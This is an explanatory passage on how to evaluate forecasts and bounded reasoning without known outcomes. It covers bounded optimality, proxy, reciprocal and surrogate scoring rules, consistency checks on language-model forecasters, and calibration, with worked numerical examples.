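Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a new odd number near 3,000 is prime. One hypothesis is that taking the ticket when the number passes Tester's checks earns an average of 65 cents. Another is that taking it whenever the number ends in 1 earns an average of 90 cents. When the agent tries the second strategy, it averages far less than 90 cents, so it should stop following it. The first strategy earns the predicted average. The agent never rejects the second hypothesis permanently, because the poor results might have been bad luck, but it has to retest it rarely enough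 that the tests cost little on average.

This guarantees nothing about any particular choice, and it doesn't determine how two such agents will treat each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies these agents can converge to. In game theory, folk theorems typically show that many outcomes can be stable when the same players meet repeatedly, so two agents could both be rational in this sense and settle into either a good or a bad arrangement.

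Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) calls an agent bounded optimal if no other program that its machine can run would do better in the same environment. A chess program that takes a year to calculate each perfect move isn't bounded optimal in a two-hour game, because a cruder program that moves in time would beat it.

Earlier writers had also sought alternatives to perfect rationality. Herbert Simon studied agents that stop searching once they find a good enough solution, and I. J. Good distinguished perfect rationality from a kind that takes into account the time and effort of thinking. Russell and Subramanian thought that Simon's work could describe real agents but didn't supply a general standard for them. They also suspected, but couldn't prove, that simple designs that would choose correctly given unlimited time are a poor starting point for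 building agents that have to act in time.

Bounded optimality can rank any two programs by how well they do, which multicalibration can't. But it requires an exact specification of the machine, the environment and the measure of success. Even a slightly faster machine might have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker, asymptotic version, in which a program only has to do as well as any other program on hard enough problems, and its machine can be faster than the other's by some constant factor.

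### Choosing the class

An advantage of using a class of judges over a single judge is that people can combine classes. If one bank manager wants forecasts that are fair to homeowners and another cares about the self-employed, they can include tests for both groups. Forecasts that pass the combined tests also pass each manager's own. Ines and Bruno couldn't combine their credences about the coin in this way, because any compromise would have been an opinion that neither of them held. But a larger class is harder to satisfy, so someone still has to decide which tests to leave out.

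The time limit is part of that decision. If people may do only five trial divisions and none finds a divisor, the best credence they can have that 3,001 is prime is 0.65. With fifteen divisions, they can be certain. Neither limit is the correct one for judging Tester, although someone with two minutes to answer has good reason to use the first.

The usual limit, polynomial time, makes Tester's credence indefensible for large numbers, because polynomial-time algorithms can test whether a number is prime. Kosoy's 22% for the licence plate therefore makes sense only for someone limited to a little mental arithmetic. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* says that polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition of a logical inductor. With slower-growing limits, the construction would run faster but learn fewer patterns.

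The distribution of questions matters as much as the time limit. Tester does well on random odd numbers near 3,000. But suppose a puzzle writer chooses only products of two primes above 13. Every number passes Tester's checks and none is prime, so his Brier penalty is 0.42 each time. Someone who always says 0.1 would get a penalty of 0.01. We can't say which of them has the better method until we decide who will be asking the questions, and people can disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about priors.

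This approach is hardest to apply to the two mathematicians with credences of 0.7 and 0.4 in an unproved theorem. The logical induction criterion allows any beliefs for a finite time, so nothing either has said so far could show that they aren't following a logical inductor. To use Kosoy's standard, we would have to treat the theorem as one of a family of similar conjectures and compare how well their methods do across the family. The mathematicians might not agree on which conjectures are similar, and even if they did, most of the family might still be open.

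## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts when the answer is unknown

An intelligence agency hiring forecasters, or a government choosing a policy this month, often can't wait for the events that would show who was right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that forecasting tournaments, which rank people by how their forecasts turn out, are a poor fit for questions about existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes very slowly.

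Some questions never get an answer. Suppose an official wants to know how many lives a mask mandate would save in a pandemic. She could ask for two forecasts, one of deaths if there is a mandate and one of deaths if there isn't, and check whichever one applies. But the difference between the two forecasts may not be the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

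For example, a forecaster thinks a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely. Without a mandate, the severe wave would kill 400,000 people and the mild one 200,000, and a mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either case. She also thinks a mandate has an 80% chance of passing in a severe wave and a 20% chance in a mild one. Her forecast is therefore 324,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 240,000 if there isn't, although she is sure that mandates save lives. The official should instead ask what would happen if the mandate took effect immediately and nothing else changed, but if the government doesn't impose the mandate, nobody will observe the answer.

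### Putting a forecast in place of the outcome

Proxy scoring compares a person's forecast with a trusted forecast instead of the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, suggest it for questions such as whether people will have travelled to Mars by 2030, since few forecasters would wait that long to be paid. In their main version, the penalty is the squared difference between the person's forecast and the trusted forecast, whereas the Brier score uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

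Scoring forecasts against an inaccurate reference forecast can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.5, the reference forecast is 0.7, and two forecasters give 0.68 and 0.52. Their proxy penalties, the squared differences from the reference, are 0.0004 and 0.0324, so the first forecaster seems far better. But their expected Brier penalties are 0.2824 and 0.2504, so the second forecaster is better.

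However, the reference doesn't have to be right every time. For example, on questions with a true probability of 0.5, it could be 0.7 half the time and 0.3 the other half.

| Forecast | Penalty when the reference says 0.7 | Penalty when it says 0.3 | Average proxy penalty | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.0004 | 0.1444 | 0.0724 | 0.2824 |
| 0.52 | 0.0324 | 0.0484 | 0.0404 | 0.2504 |

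The reference is still wrong by 0.2 on every question, but the average proxy penalties now rank the forecasters correctly. They also differ by 0.032, the same amount as the expected Brier penalties. This is because the average proxy penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the reference's mean, plus the reference's variance, which is the same for every forecaster and so doesn't affect the ranking.

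Witkowski and colleagues prove that this score is strictly proper if and only if the reference is unbiased, meaning that across questions with the same true probability, whatever it is, the reference averages to that probability. The real outcome is an unbiased reference, because it is 1 with the true probability and 0 otherwise.

In mathematics, requiring the reference forecast to be unbiased is too demanding to be useful. The true probability of a theorem is 1, and numbers between 0 and 1 can average 1 only if all of them are 1. An unbiased reference would therefore have to be certain of every theorem, like the ideal reasoner.

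A judge could use her own credence as the reference. The proxy penalties would then rank forecasts in the same order as her expected Brier scores for them. Her own credence would always rank first, so nobody could show that they know more than she does. Suppose the reference is Tester's credence of 0.65 that a number is prime when it passes his checks, which cover only five divisors. Someone who does all fifteen divisions and knows the answer gets a penalty of 0.12 if the number is prime and 0.42 if it isn't, while someone who copies Tester gets a penalty of 0.

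Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scoring on the third year of the Good Judgment Project, which collected forecasts of political events for the US intelligence community. They used 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions. They scored each forecast against the average forecast, which they first moved away from 0.5, so that an average of 0.7 became 0.84. They made this adjustment because people often have separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely, and two people each see a different toss land heads. Each should give heads a probability of 0.68 on the next toss, but the two tosses together support 0.76.

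They then took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, they used the outcomes of 30 questions to decide who was better, and checked whether proxy scores on up to 30 other questions picked the same person. With 30 questions, proxy scores picked the same person 65% of the time, compared with 71% for scores based on real outcomes.

The comparison is noisy, because 30 outcomes don't always identify the better forecaster. If each of two separate sets of outcomes identifies the better forecaster with probability c, they agree with probability c² + (1 − c)², so 71% agreement implies that each is right about 82% of the time. By the same reasoning, proxy scoring picks the better forecaster about 73% of the time, which is good for a method that uses no outcomes, since guessing would be right half the time. With four questions or fewer, proxy scoring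 did slightly better than real outcomes, probably because a single outcome is a very noisy guide to skill. The test didn't show what would happen if people knew their pay depended on the average forecast.

### Paying people to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two teams, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, her best prediction of their median may be her own best estimate of the truth.

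But people can agree without being right. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody can gain by changing only their own answer. Karger and colleagues show that the first two answers stop being stable if Anna always does the serious modelling and the others know that someone will. The prize must also be large enough, and everyone must expect serious modelling to lead to the same number.

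A forecaster may also know something the other team doesn't. If she has read an untranslated article that raises her credence from 0.6 to 0.9, but expects the other team to say 0.6, she can expect a better score by saying 0.6. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help less when knowledge is hard to find or explain, and experts are often consulted for that kind of knowledge.

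Their first study tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, COVID-19 cases and the temperature in New York. Some could win a prize for forecasts close to the outcomes, some for forecasts close to those of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", who had excelled in an earlier tournament, and some had no reward for accuracy (the unscored group). Each person gave a middle estimate and four others to show how uncertain they were. The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where lower is better and the unscored group's mean is 0.

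| Group | People | Error in middle estimates | Error in all five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both scored groups did better than the unscored group on the middle estimates, and the small difference between the two scored groups could easily be due to chance. On all five estimates taken together, the reciprocal group did somewhat worse than the group scored against outcomes. That result is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distances from all five numbers to the outcome, so people score better by putting the numbers close together even when they are unsure. The typical range was wider in the reciprocal group on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two.

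The second study used questions with no known answers. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. The teams worked separately, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Both thought that a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order together would save the most lives, and their combined forecast was that this would prevent over 40,000 deaths that year.

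Such close agreement suggests that the rankings weren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they were right. The forecasters also predicted deaths without any new policy, and people could check those predictions. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Later research partly supports the policy rankings. Like the forecasters, it found that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings had relatively weak effects, but it found less evidence for stay-at-home orders than their high ranking suggests. Karger and colleagues point out that those orders were often less strict than the one in their question.

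Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something slightly different.

### Correcting for errors in the reference

Liu, Wang and Chen developed surrogate scoring in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*. The method assumes that the reference is biased and tries to remove the bias. Suppose a yes-or-no reference answer is "no" for 20% of the questions whose true answer is yes, and "yes" for 10% of those whose true answer is no. A forecaster gives yes a probability of 0.8. Her Brier penalty should be 0.04 if the truth is yes and 0.64 if it is no. If we score her against the reference as if it were the truth, her average penalty when the truth is yes is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, four times too high.

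The correction replaces the two penalties:

- If the reference says yes, she gets (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64)/0.7 = −0.131.
- If the reference says no, she gets (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04)/0.7 = 0.726.

The 0.7 is 1 minus the two error rates. The averages are correct even though one penalty is negative. When the truth is yes, her average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.131) + 0.2 × 0.726 = 0.04. When it is no, her average is 0.1 × (−0.131) + 0.9 × 0.726 = 0.64. The same correction works for any strictly proper score.

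*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows that the reference is useless exactly when its two error rates add up to 1, because it is then equally likely to be "yes" whether the true answer is yes or no. If the rates add up to nearly 1, the correction divides by a number close to zero and the scores become very noisy.

The harder problem is to find the error rates without knowing any true answers. Liu and colleagues take each question's reference from a randomly chosen forecaster other than the one they are scoring. They turn that person's forecast into a yes or no with a weighted coin, so that a forecast of 0.8 becomes yes 80% of the time. They then calculate how often one such answer is yes, how often two from different people are both yes, and how often three are. Let q be the share of questions whose true answer is yes, r the chance that the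 reference says yes when the truth is yes, and w the chance that it says yes when the truth is no. If people's errors are independent once we fix the true answer, then

- one yes: qr + (1 − q)w
- two yeses: qr² + (1 − q)w²
- three yeses: qr³ + (1 − q)w³

With q = 0.6, r = 0.8 and w = 0.1, these are 0.52, 0.388 and 0.3076. Solving for q, r and w from the three numbers gives the right values, but also q = 0.4, r = 0.1 and w = 0.8, which would mean the forecasters are usually wrong. Collecting more forecasts cannot distinguish the two cases, so the organiser has to know whether more than half of the true answers are yes.

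The assumption about independent errors matters most. Suppose all three forecasters copy their answers from one newspaper, and 60% of those answers are yes. Then any one forecaster answers yes with frequency 0.6, and so do any two together and all three together. The values q = 0.6, r = 1 and w = 0 satisfy the equations, which would mean that the forecasters never make mistakes, however often the newspaper is wrong. The method also assumes that the questions are similar enough for each person to have the same error rates on all of them, which seems doubtful for a mixture of questions about wars, elections and new technologies.

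Liu and colleagues compared surrogate scores with real scores in 14 sets of forecasts and quiz answers. For each of three scoring rules, the correlation was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 sets. The surrogate scores were about 20% too low on average, but this wouldn't change the ranking if it affected everyone equally. Of the forecasters whom surrogate scoring placed in the top 10%, about 40% were also in the top 10% by the Brier score. When the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell, and proxy scoring more often had a very high correlation with the Brier score.

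Many of these questions suited a method that relies on other people's forecasts. In the seven sets from forecasting competitions, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions. Nobody knows whether the majority does nearly as well on questions about the next century. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) notes that the experiments didn't examine how well the scores measure accuracy when people behave strategically. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that used surrogate scores for scientific claims, many of which nobody would test again. The researchers say that without those tests, they can't claim much about whether the experts they found were really the best.

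### Checking forecasts against each other

Another approach is to check a forecaster's probabilities against each other, which needs no reference. If someone gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, we know before the election that something is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use ten checks of this kind. One is that an event can't be more likely than something it implies. Another is that the probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, must equal the probability of both P and Q.

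They measure an inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts in a market with logarithmic scoring. For the candidate's 0.5 and 0.6, the profit is about 0.01, which is their threshold for failing a check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but those forecasts would give the trader about 0.057, because this measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

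Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built from eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared their consistency with their Brier scores on questions that had since been settled. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. For some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9, but others gave little information. The models date from 2024, and the researchers only hypothesize that the pattern will hold for better forecasters and more distant questions. They have published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028.

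They then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. They used a program to put several related questions to a model and adjust its answers to be consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program was optimised for, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

That is consistent with the theorem that moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy, because the theorem is about total accuracy over all the related questions. For example, when the woman with credences of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p moves both to 0.5, her penalty on p alone rises from 0.16 to 0.25 if p is true. The guaranteed improvement is also small when the inconsistency is small.

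Improving accuracy directly seems to work better. Researchers later trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on forecasting questions made from news reports. Its accuracy and calibration became competitive with those of much larger models, and its long-term forecasts became much more consistent. Good forecasters are probably consistent because they understand the subject. If so, removing contradictions from a poor forecaster's answers wouldn't make up for a lack of understanding.

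A perfectly consistent forecaster can also be badly wrong. Bruno believes that coins favour him, so he has credence 0.85 in heads and 0.15 in tails, and he could answer every further question about the coin consistently with these numbers. He would pass all ten checks whether the coin was fair or had two tails. The checks can identify some bad forecasters, but they can't show which of two people with coherent views of the next century has the better forecasts.

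### What a record of past forecasts shows

When the answers to current questions are unknown, people often rely on a forecaster's record on earlier ones. A common test is calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Psychologists have often found a mismatch, and many have concluded that people are irrationally overconfident.

Dorst argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, because we should often expect rational people to be miscalibrated. Suppose a quiz asks which of two cities is larger, and the only clue is which one is more famous. The clue is right 90% of the time on half of such quizzes, the easy ones, and 60% of the time on the other half, the hard ones. Someone who can't tell which kind of quiz she has should be 75% confident in each answer. She will then look underconfident on an easy quiz and overconfident on a hard one, though she has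 made no mistake in either case. Rational people can even be certain to fail a calibration test, as when a single digit of π that they can't predict settles a long series of questions.

Dorst proposes estimating how miscalibrated a rational person would probably be on a particular test, and comparing people with that estimate. This requires a view about what evidence the people being tested had and what it supported, so someone still has to choose a perspective from which to judge them. A good calibration record also doesn't prove much about reasoning, because a person who gives every odd number near 3,000 a 25% chance of being prime is well calibrated without doing any division.

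The same caution applies to the forecasters who expected about 110,000 Americans to die of COVID-19 in 2021. Their forecasts were far too low, but they all faced the same pandemic, so one surprise could have made nearly all of them wrong. To judge whether they reasoned badly, we would have to ask what the evidence supported in August 2020.
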